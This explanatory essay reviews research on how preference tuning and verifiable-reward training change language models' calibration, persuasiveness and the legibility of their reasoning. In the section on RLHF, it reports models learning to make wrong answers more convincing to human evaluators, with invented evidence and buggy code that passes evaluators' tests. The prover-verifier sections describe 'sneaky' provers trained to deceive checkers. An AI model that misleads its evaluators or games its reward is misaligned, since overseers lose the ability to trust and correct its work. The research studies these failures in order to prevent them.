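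Suppose the original model gives these two answers equal probability. With β = 1, the tuned model picks the preferred answer 73% of the time, as often as the people do. Weakening the penalty pushes this moderate preference toward certainty, so the model picks the same answer 88% of the time with β = 0.5 and more than 99% of the time with β = 0.2.

Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They argue that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two answers will do the same with four options on an exam, even when the option it favors is wrong. This is plausible, but their main experiments compare models that have already been trained and methods for repairing them. A more direct test would train one model with several strengths of preference tuning and measure whether overconfidence increased with the strength.

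### Repairing the probabilities

If preference tuning only exaggerates a model's probabilities, raising the temperature should undo much of the damage. A temperature of T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the other three, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to 0.68 and 0.11. The top option stays the same, so accuracy does not change if the model always picks it.

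Kadavath and colleagues tried adjusting the temperature of a model that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked very badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Applying the same temperature to every question can't add information about individual questions, so the tuned model's probabilities must still have contained most of the information needed for good calibration. RLHF had mainly changed how this model expressed that information.

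The formula for ideal RLHF shows when changing the temperature would exactly restore the model's original probabilities. If the reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of the original probability, so that judges favour answers the model was already more likely to give, RLHF raises every probability to the same power, and a single temperature can reverse this. If judges favour answers for some other reason, such as a confident tone, no single temperature will restore the original probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature change could not fix.

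Xiao and colleagues report less encouraging results. Their table of ECEs, shortened here, compares temperature scaling with a second fix, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning.

| Model | After preference tuning | With a temperature | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
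| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Adjusting the temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error. The remaining error could come from lost information or from a distortion that varies from question to question, which a single temperature cannot correct.

In the version of calibration-aware fine-tuning shown above, the model trains on the correct answer letters for 3,000 exam questions. Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. The fine-tuning lowered ECE more than temperature scaling did, but it is weaker evidence about what information the tuned model had retained. Training on answers can teach new information as well as recover old information, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points.

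On ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in the repair, adjusting the temperature worked as well as fine-tuning for the Tulu model and slightly better for Vicuna. For Olmo 2 it barely helped, lowering expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.133 to 0.116, while fine-tuning lowered it to 0.023. A repair that works on one set of questions may do little on another, even for the same model.

Neither repair required giving up what preference tuning had achieved, so overconfidence was apparently not a necessary side effect of making these models more popular. On AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, fine-tuning for calibration raised the Tulu model's score from 21.4 to 22.6 and lowered Olmo 2's from 24.2 to 22.9.

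Training for higher accuracy made calibration worse. When Xiao and colleagues also trained the models on the text of the questions, with a penalty for calibration error, the Tulu model's accuracy on similar questions rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.090. They explain that a model can be perfectly calibrated up to a certain accuracy, beyond which some calibration error is unavoidable. The extra accuracy was mostly confined to the kinds of question in the training set, since both versions of the Tulu model scored 80% on ARC-Challenge. Training on the calibration penalty alone produced a model that guessed at random, with an accuracy of 25% and an ECE close to zero.

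### Putting confidence into the reward

Correcting a model's calibration after training does not change the original training objective. An alternative is to reward the model during training for stating its confidence accurately. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use human judges, but it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and gives no reward for "I don't know."

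At MIT, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence counts. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, gives an answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward and the second is a Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

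p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p = 0.6 of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns the model 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The best policy is always to state a confidence q equal to p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

That second property is easy to lose. A reward based only on the Brier penalty, or only on a logarithmic penalty, would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a point for correctness fixes this for the Brier penalty, which can never exceed 1, but does not always fix it for the logarithmic penalty. With the logarithmic penalty and the added point, an honest answer at p = 0.6 earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence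 earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA with the key paragraphs present and on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

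| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, probability of answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

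RLVR lowered ECE on its training task, HotpotQA, and raised it on other tasks. Differences in accuracy gains could explain both results. With an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37, the RLVR model must have reported close to 100% confidence almost every time. The base model's figures imply a confidence of about 93%, if it was overconfident throughout. On HotpotQA, ECE fell because accuracy rose by 23 points towards a confidence that was already too high. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence increased the error.

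The RLVR model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. On HotpotQA, however, the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answers separated them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. On that task, the model still held useful information about uncertainty after RLVR, but its stated confidence did not reflect it. RLCR trained the model to express that information, but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

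On the other tasks, RLCR appears to have made the model better at telling which of its answers were wrong, even though it never saw these kinds of question in training. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the base model and 0.60 for the RLVR model's token probabilities. A model that had only learned to state lower confidence would have a better ECE but the same AUROC. The RLCR model was still far from well calibrated on these tasks, and Damani and colleagues found that it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

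The comparison is not quite even, because only the RLCR model was trained to state its confidence. So the researchers gave the RLVR model the RLCR prompt, which asks for an analysis of possible errors before the confidence figure. Its ECE improved only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 elsewhere. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09 and 0.26. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and prompting for a small part.

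Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern. On maths tests, RLVR was 72.9% accurate with an ECE of 0.26, and RLCR was 72.7% accurate with an ECE of 0.10. On other subjects, RLCR had about half the calibration error of RLVR (0.25 against 0.49) but was 1.6 points less accurate. The maths-trained RLVR model's token probabilities were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on maths (AUROC 0.52), so they don't always contain the information found on HotpotQA. A separate seven-billion-parameter model, trained to judge the RLVR model's solutions, reached 0.78, so the solutions evidently contained signs of error, but detecting them took a second large model.

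### Later versions of the calibration reward

RLCR's loss of accuracy is larger in some other models. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran RLVR and RLCR on three models and also tested their own method, RL-ARC. They trained the models on maths problems and tested them on six maths benchmarks, some much harder than the ones above.

| Model | Maths accuracy: RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC | ECE on other tasks: RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC |
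|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

RLCR improved calibration in all three, but it lowered the Llama model's mathematics score by more than 7 points. The proof that RLCR favours the most likely answer applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach. The reward formula is one possible reason. For a given confidence q, a right answer is rewarded 2q more than a wrong one, whereas under RLVR the difference is always 1. When the model states a confidence of 0.1 on a hard problem, the difference is only 0.2, so a rare success gets little reinforcement. None of these runs tests that explanation.

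RL-ARC has the model report a second figure, its confidence that the reasoning is sound. When the answer is right, the reward includes a penalty for any gap between the two figures, which discourages the model from being sure of an answer it reached by doubtful steps. When the answer is wrong, the penalty grows with the model's confidence in its reasoning. RL-ARC gave lower calibration error than RLCR on all three models and recovered much of the lost accuracy, although the Llama model still scored almost 3 points lower than it did with RLVR.

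Another 2026 method, Behavioral Calibration, combines confidence figures that the model states throughout its reasoning. In Lee and Lee's tests, it performed about as well as RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen3-8B it matched RLCR in mathematics, but its ECE on other tasks was 0.31, compared with 0.22 for RLCR. Lee and Lee developed a competing method, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The large gap between RLVR and RLCR is better established because two separate teams have measured it.

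## Optimising for human approval

A calibration reward needs a reference answer, and many requests to a chatbot have none. When developers use preference tuning for these requests, approval can rise because the answers improve or because the model gets better at winning approval. To distinguish the two, researchers need a task where people judge the answers and the truth is also known.

### Approval and correctness side by side

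Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied RLHF to two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. On QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. On APPS, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every official test (34 per problem on average). Both starting models had about seven billion parameters and had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on their respective tasks.

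For QuALITY they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with about 2.4 simple tests each. The two-test rule's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

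Paid evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced them. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, far too little time to read the whole passage. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| | QuALITY, reward from judgements of arguments | QuALITY, reward from Arena votes | APPS, two easiest tests |
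|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs, so nearly all the extra approval must have gone to wrong answers. On APPS, approval rose by 14.3 points and evaluation errors by 14.4. If correctness stayed the same, approvals of wrong programs grew by about 14 points, as a share of all programs, and approvals of right ones did not grow. The same calculation for the Arena reward gives increases of about 8 points for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. For the other QuALITY reward, it gives an increase of about 11 points for wrong answers and a fall of about 5 for right ones.

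The QuALITY error rates are also close to an assistive metric, because the evaluators were in effect answering the question with the model's argument as an aid. Their accuracy fell from 57% to 42% in one run and from 59% to 52% in the other, where chance is 50%. These figures are slightly rough because "not sure" counted as rejecting the model's answer. A developer who tracked approval instead of how often people ended up with the right answer would have recorded an improvement.

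Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain their additional errors. The effect was also widespread. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors after RLHF. With only ten programmers, though, the APPS increase is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.049).

Before RLHF, wrong answers on QuALITY were often easy to spot. The model would start by defending answer A and end up defending B, or invent irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, some of it statistical, was more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests, which the programs often passed. One program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8%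 of the official tests. The pre-RLHF version passed 58.3% of the official tests, and evaluators easily found the error in its clearer code.

Wen and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded true correctness. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less. This suggests that the damage came from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute over the setup

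In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the published code and found that it cut each QuALITY story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened story did not contain enough to settle the question. The language model therefore seldom had enough information to identify the right answer, and the reward models, which received no story, could never check it, so sounding convincing was nearly the only way to earn more reward.

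According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that these limits were part of the design, because real supervisors often lack the time or information to check an answer. That fairly describes many human judges, but it does not explain why the model being trained should also lack the text, which a developer would normally supply. The original paper also presents its pipeline as standard, and Chandna and colleagues object that it does not mention the missing text.

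The researchers then reran the experiment with the Arena-based reward, giving both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original run, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. Approval training can evidently improve correctness when both models have the information they need. When the researchers restored only the cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts must explain why it stopped falling, but the researchers did not test which.

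The rerun had no human evaluators, so it does not show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. A model could improve to 72% and still have its errors accepted more often than before. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task. In that task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, so the programming result is harder to dismiss than the QuALITY one. Its weakness is that the reward used two easy tests as a stand-in for a person's opinion. The evidence that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing is therefore suggestive, and the size of the effect in normal practice is unknown.

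### Training on votes

Developers also have a commercial reason to optimise for Chatbot Arena votes, because the votes feed a public ranking that they advertise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much Arena data might help. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. They fine-tuned one seven-billion-parameter base model three times, varying only the share of training data taken from Arena comparisons. The rest of the data covered instructions, multilingual tasks, maths and code.

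| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, as judge, preferred its answer to one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate more than doubled, while knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains do not carry over from the Arena to general ability.

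The experiment supports a weaker claim, because MMLU is a poor test of whether fine-tuning added a skill. Fine-tuning rarely changes MMLU much. In Olmo 3's later training stages, MMLU hardly moved even when other scores changed a great deal. We would expect a flat MMLU score whether the ArenaHard gain came from a more appealing style or from real skill with the kinds of request Arena users make. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward for winning votes.

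Arena, the company that now runs the site, objected that the gain was measured with a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this objection and cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the human rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one that has trained on the same kind of prompt. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. So the experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly raise a score meant to predict Arena votes, but it doesn't show how many votes the model would have won.

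Developers can also optimise for votes without training on them, by entering several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. A version can win by chance, but Arena calculates that luck adds only about 11 points to a score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. If so, selection mostly favours versions that voters really prefer, though these may not be more useful.

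### Llama 4 and style control

Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick ranked far apart on Arena. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Meta's launch announcement of April 2025, which lists an "experimental chat version" with an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. Days later, in a statement Willison also quotes, the site's operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". They added the publicly released version to the ranking, and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post that found it in 32nd place.

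By then the site already had a way to estimate how much of a model's score came from style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Style control adds a term for each measurable feature of style. For length alone, this gives

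P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz), with z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Suppose A's answers are 600 tokens long and B's are 200, so z = 0.5, and A wins 62% of the votes. The ordinary ranking puts A's strength 0.5 above B's. If votes across all models give γ = 1, length accounts for the whole lead, and the length-adjusted ranking rates the two models equally.

Li and colleagues controlled for length, headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most by far. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons, but much of that advantage may come from other differences between the answers. When all the features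 were fitted together, length had a coefficient of 0.24 and no other feature exceeded 0.05 in size. Emojis had almost no effect. The experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 dropped in rank, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

Length and formatting explain little of the gap between the two Llama 4 versions. The Decoder found that controlling for them moved the experimental version only from second to fifth place, still far above the released version's eventual rank. The rest of the gap could come from tone, some aspect of style that the controls leave out, or better answers.

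Li and colleagues note that correcting for length may also take away credit for ability, because working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more often correct. They say that settling this would require randomised trials in which length varies independently of content.

### Whether persuasiveness is an ability

If persuasiveness counts as an ability, approval training may have changed what the models can do after all, in a direction that no developer asked for. There is a good case for counting it, because getting a wrong program past an attentive student with ten minutes and a set of tests is a task with a measurable success rate, and the models became better at it. The improvement also extended beyond the training signal, since none of the evaluators took part in the training runs that Wen and colleagues measured, and the tests they wrote were new to the model.

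Fooling evaluators can count as an ability even if it depends on their limits, such as having only three minutes to read a long passage. Chess ability also shows only against an opponent, and few people would call it a matter of style for that reason. But a persuasion score needs a description of the judge, because a model that fools hurried readers half the time may hardly ever fool an expert with an afternoon to spare.

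The pattern of approvals is a more serious problem for the idea that the models became more persuasive in general. Such a model should also have won more approval for its right answers, many of which evaluators were still rejecting. Yet approvals of right answers hardly rose in two of the runs and apparently fell in the third. The models seem to have learned only to avoid the kinds of error that evaluators knew how to find, without making fewer errors.

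Researchers could test whether RLHF gave models a new ability to deceive evaluators by telling the pre-RLHF model to argue as convincingly as possible, or to avoid obvious bugs, and checking whether it deceived them just as often. A prompt seems unlikely to be enough for programs, because the code has to work on simple inputs and instructions alone do not guarantee that. A prompt probably would be enough to make a chat answer longer or more cheerful, so the part of an Arena score that comes from length and tone is best classed as presentation.

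## Rewarding correct answers makes solutions harder to check

Wen and colleagues found that rewarding true correctness did much less harm than rewarding approval. But a correctness reward is usually the same whether the working is clear or unreadable. This is harmless when a program checks every answer, but people mostly ask models for answers they don't already have, and they need the working to decide whether to believe the result. Researchers use "legibility" to mean how easily a person or a weaker model can check a solution.

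### Training on the final answer alone

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured how rewarding correct answers affects legibility. They used RLVR to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. The model had already been lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text that included human-written derivations.

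Accuracy rose strongly, but the solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were mostly unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. After about 8,000 steps, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

The researchers then showed contractors solutions from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. The contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They could reliably tell which of the starting model's solutions were correct, but became slower and less accurate with the trained model's. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. The decline was largest on problems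 the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

The human study was fairly large, with 75 contractors and almost 16,000 judgements across this experiment and the one below. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from every stage, so the model's higher accuracy cannot explain the change. However, the study may have exaggerated it. The instructions told contractors to judge the whole solution, but the experiment defined right and wrong by the final answer, so it would have marked a contractor wrong for rejecting a garbled derivation with a correct answer. A stronger model's remaining mistakes may also be subtler, and so harder to spot even in clear prose.

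### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions legible by training the model that writes them, the prover, against a much weaker checker, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

The prover and verifier were meant to have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those written to deceive it by a model as capable as the prover. Soundness makes acceptance informative, since a verifier that accepted everything would also satisfy completeness.

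Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and the verifier learns to score the right ones above the wrong ones.
2. The prover trains against this verifier, with a prompt that assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones.
3. The new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, join the training data for the next verifier, so the same trick stops working and the sneaky prover has to find another.

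Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the verifier's training data change. The prover and verifier train on separate halves of the problem set.

The reward compares solutions to the same problem. If v is a solution's verifier score minus the average score for the batch, the reward is

R = v, if v > 0 and the solution fits the role
R = −v, if v > 0 and the solution does not fit the role
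R = −1, if v ≤ 0

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average of 1 gives v values of 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the second and third solutions are correct, a helpful prover receives −2, 1, −1 and −1. The third solution is correct but receives the same reward as the fourth, which is wrong, because the verifier scored both below average. The helpful prover therefore receives a positive reward only for solutions that are both correct and easy for a weak model to accept. A sneaky prover would receive 2, −1, −1 and −1 for the same four solutions.

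A second version of the reward put correctness first. Any solution that fitted the prover's role earned its verifier score, and any other earned a fixed penalty. Training with this reward worked less well, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need longer to fool later verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, which would let a verifier tell them apart without learning to find errors.

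### The legibility tax

Under the first reward, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see. One early wrong solution answered a question about lemonade sales by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one, about painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon, was sensible except that it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so used four gallons in its answer instead of three. The verifiers also improved, and new sneaky provers trained separately to attack them generally needed more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds.

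The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds of training, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's. No people took part in the training, so the changes that made solutions easier for a small model to check evidently also made them easier for people to check, on the same kind of problem.

OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with correctness alone. Together, these figures imply a starting accuracy of about 40%. The legibility tax is the accuracy given up to keep solutions easy to check, here about 20 points.

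Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how the reader uses the solutions. Suppose that readers misjudge 10% of the legible solutions and twice as many of the others, and that they are equally likely to err on right and wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the results would be:

| | Trained with the game | Trained for correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 60 | 80 |
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 64 |
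| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 4 |

On these assumptions, the less legible model serves its readers better. They accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, because the model makes half as many mistakes for them to miss. The comparison reverses if readers misjudge more than 20% of the legible solutions, or if they miss a much larger share of the less legible model's errors than of the legible model's. Given the contractors' results on the hardest problems, the latter is possible. An assistive metric would count what readers end up accepting, because a score for legibility or accuracy alone would not settle which model to use.

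It is also unclear how much of the tax is unavoidable. The reward penalises correct solutions that the verifier scores poorly, which may discourage some successful methods. Kirchner and colleagues also used one set of weights for both prover roles, and they think this may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. They trained the correctness-only model until its solutions were unreadable, although an earlier version would have been more legible and less accurate. Comparing the two methods at equal legibility would give a fairer estimate, and they accept that theirs may be too pessimistic.

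### Verifiers of the wrong size

The game worked similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. If a verifier is too weak to check anything, the prover can only learn which phrases the verifier scores highly. One solution, to a problem that asked for the age of a girl's father, repeated phrases about "useful concepts" many times and concluded that he paid 385 dollars.

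When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. A strong verifier may also follow solutions that people cannot, in which case training puts little pressure on the prover to write clearly. The researchers could not rule out that the failures came from poor training settings for the smallest and largest verifiers.

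The human judgements for the equal-sized verifier came from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten contractors saw solutions from successive rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their scores. The evidence that people found later sneaky solutions harder to judge comes from the same pilot. Fatigue could have caused that decline, although practice should have made the contractors better. The pilot also tested a version without roles, in which the prover's reward was only the verifier's score, much as in RLHF. Contractors did not become significantly better at judging those solutions. The main comparison uses the larger study, in which solutions appeared in random order, so it doesn't depend on the pilot.

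The problems were easy, and most contractors could presumably have solved them with enough time. With ten minutes instead of 45 seconds, they might have judged the solutions from correctness training just as well, and those solutions would only have taken longer to check. Extra time may help less on problems beyond the reader's own ability. Kirchner and colleagues trained and tested only on grade-school mathematics, so they could not tell whether legibility would carry over to other subjects. The method also requires training problems with known answers.

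### Separating solving from explaining

Legibility seems to be a matter of presentation, which researchers could test by having another model rewrite the correctness-trained model's solutions. If a rewritten solution is easy to check and keeps the same answer, the original model had lost little except clear writing. Kirchner and colleagues proposed this kind of rewriting as future work. They thought it might also be safer than training the original reasoning to be legible, because such training could lower accuracy and teach a model to hide its intentions.

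Kim and Lee built such a system by first training a solver for correct answers only, then freezing it and training a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. As in the original game, the translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, while in the sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7B, and the verifier from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.

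Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness required every answer to be correct, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the correct answers. A model can therefore be wrong on some problems and still be perfectly checkable. But a faithful translator sometimes has to present a wrong solution, and in the idealised game it would then try to convince the verifier of something false. In practice, Kim and Lee make the reward negative when a faithful translation of a wrong solution scores above average.

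Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

With the translator, the system lost one correct answer out of 1,024. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and tells it to finish with that answer, so copying a number is enough to preserve accuracy. The result shows that the translator followed its instructions. For the legibility tax to be zero, the translated solutions would also have to be easier to check.

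Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing arguments in the second round than in the first. In one discouraging example, the problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the faithful translator multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, added 42 and gave the correct answer, 168. After eight rounds, it left out the addition and went straight from 126 to 168. The sneaky translator's final version has the same two steps but concludes with 126, so a reader who checked the working would find the wrong answer better supported than the right one.

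This is a single example, but it suggests a weakness of easy problems. A verifier that can do the sum itself doesn't need the explanation, and may accept a translation because the answer is right. Training would then do little to make the translator include the steps a reader needs. Harder problems would make a better test, as would asking people to judge translations of both right and wrong solutions under a time limit.

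The 22.3% for the original game is also hard to interpret. It implies a tax of 35 points, much larger than OpenAI's 20, but Kim and Lee used different models, a different training algorithm and different prompts, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could not catch up. Besides separating the tasks, their own system lets the solver work through the problem before the translator writes anything, while the prover in the original game has to write its final explanation straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the prover's lack of prior reasoning may be another main cause of the tax. If so, a single model that reasoned privately and then wrote a clear solution might avoid much of it.

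### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before giving the user a shorter answer. Developers train them largely with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model this way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following the output format.

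*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, particularly English and Chinese. The base model had been trained on both, and the reward didn't penalize mixing them. A bilingual reader might still follow such reasoning, so this is a milder problem than the unintelligible solutions in OpenAI's experiment.

For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then added a reward for keeping to one language during reinforcement learning. They compared training with and without this reward and found that it slightly reduced performance. Nature Asia still lists mixed languages among the model's limitations. The reward also covers only the language of a trace, so a trace written wholly in English can still skip steps or contain errors.

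### How readable reasoning traces are

Later measurements give very different impressions of the same models. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the traces of five reasoning models on difficult science questions, mathematics problems and puzzles. It scored each trace for legibility (whether the user could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Average legibility ranged from 97% to almost 100% and coverage from 95% to 99%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% for legibility, despite occasionally switching to Chinese.

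These scores show that RLVR has not generally made traces unintelligible, at least in the models of 2025, but not that people can check them. Emmons and colleagues included only correct answers, did not penalise length or wrong turns, and used a rater that follows mathematics much better than most readers do. The rater's scores did fall, as they should, when the researchers damaged traces by encoding the text or deleting steps, but a long argument can be easy to follow even if one step is false.

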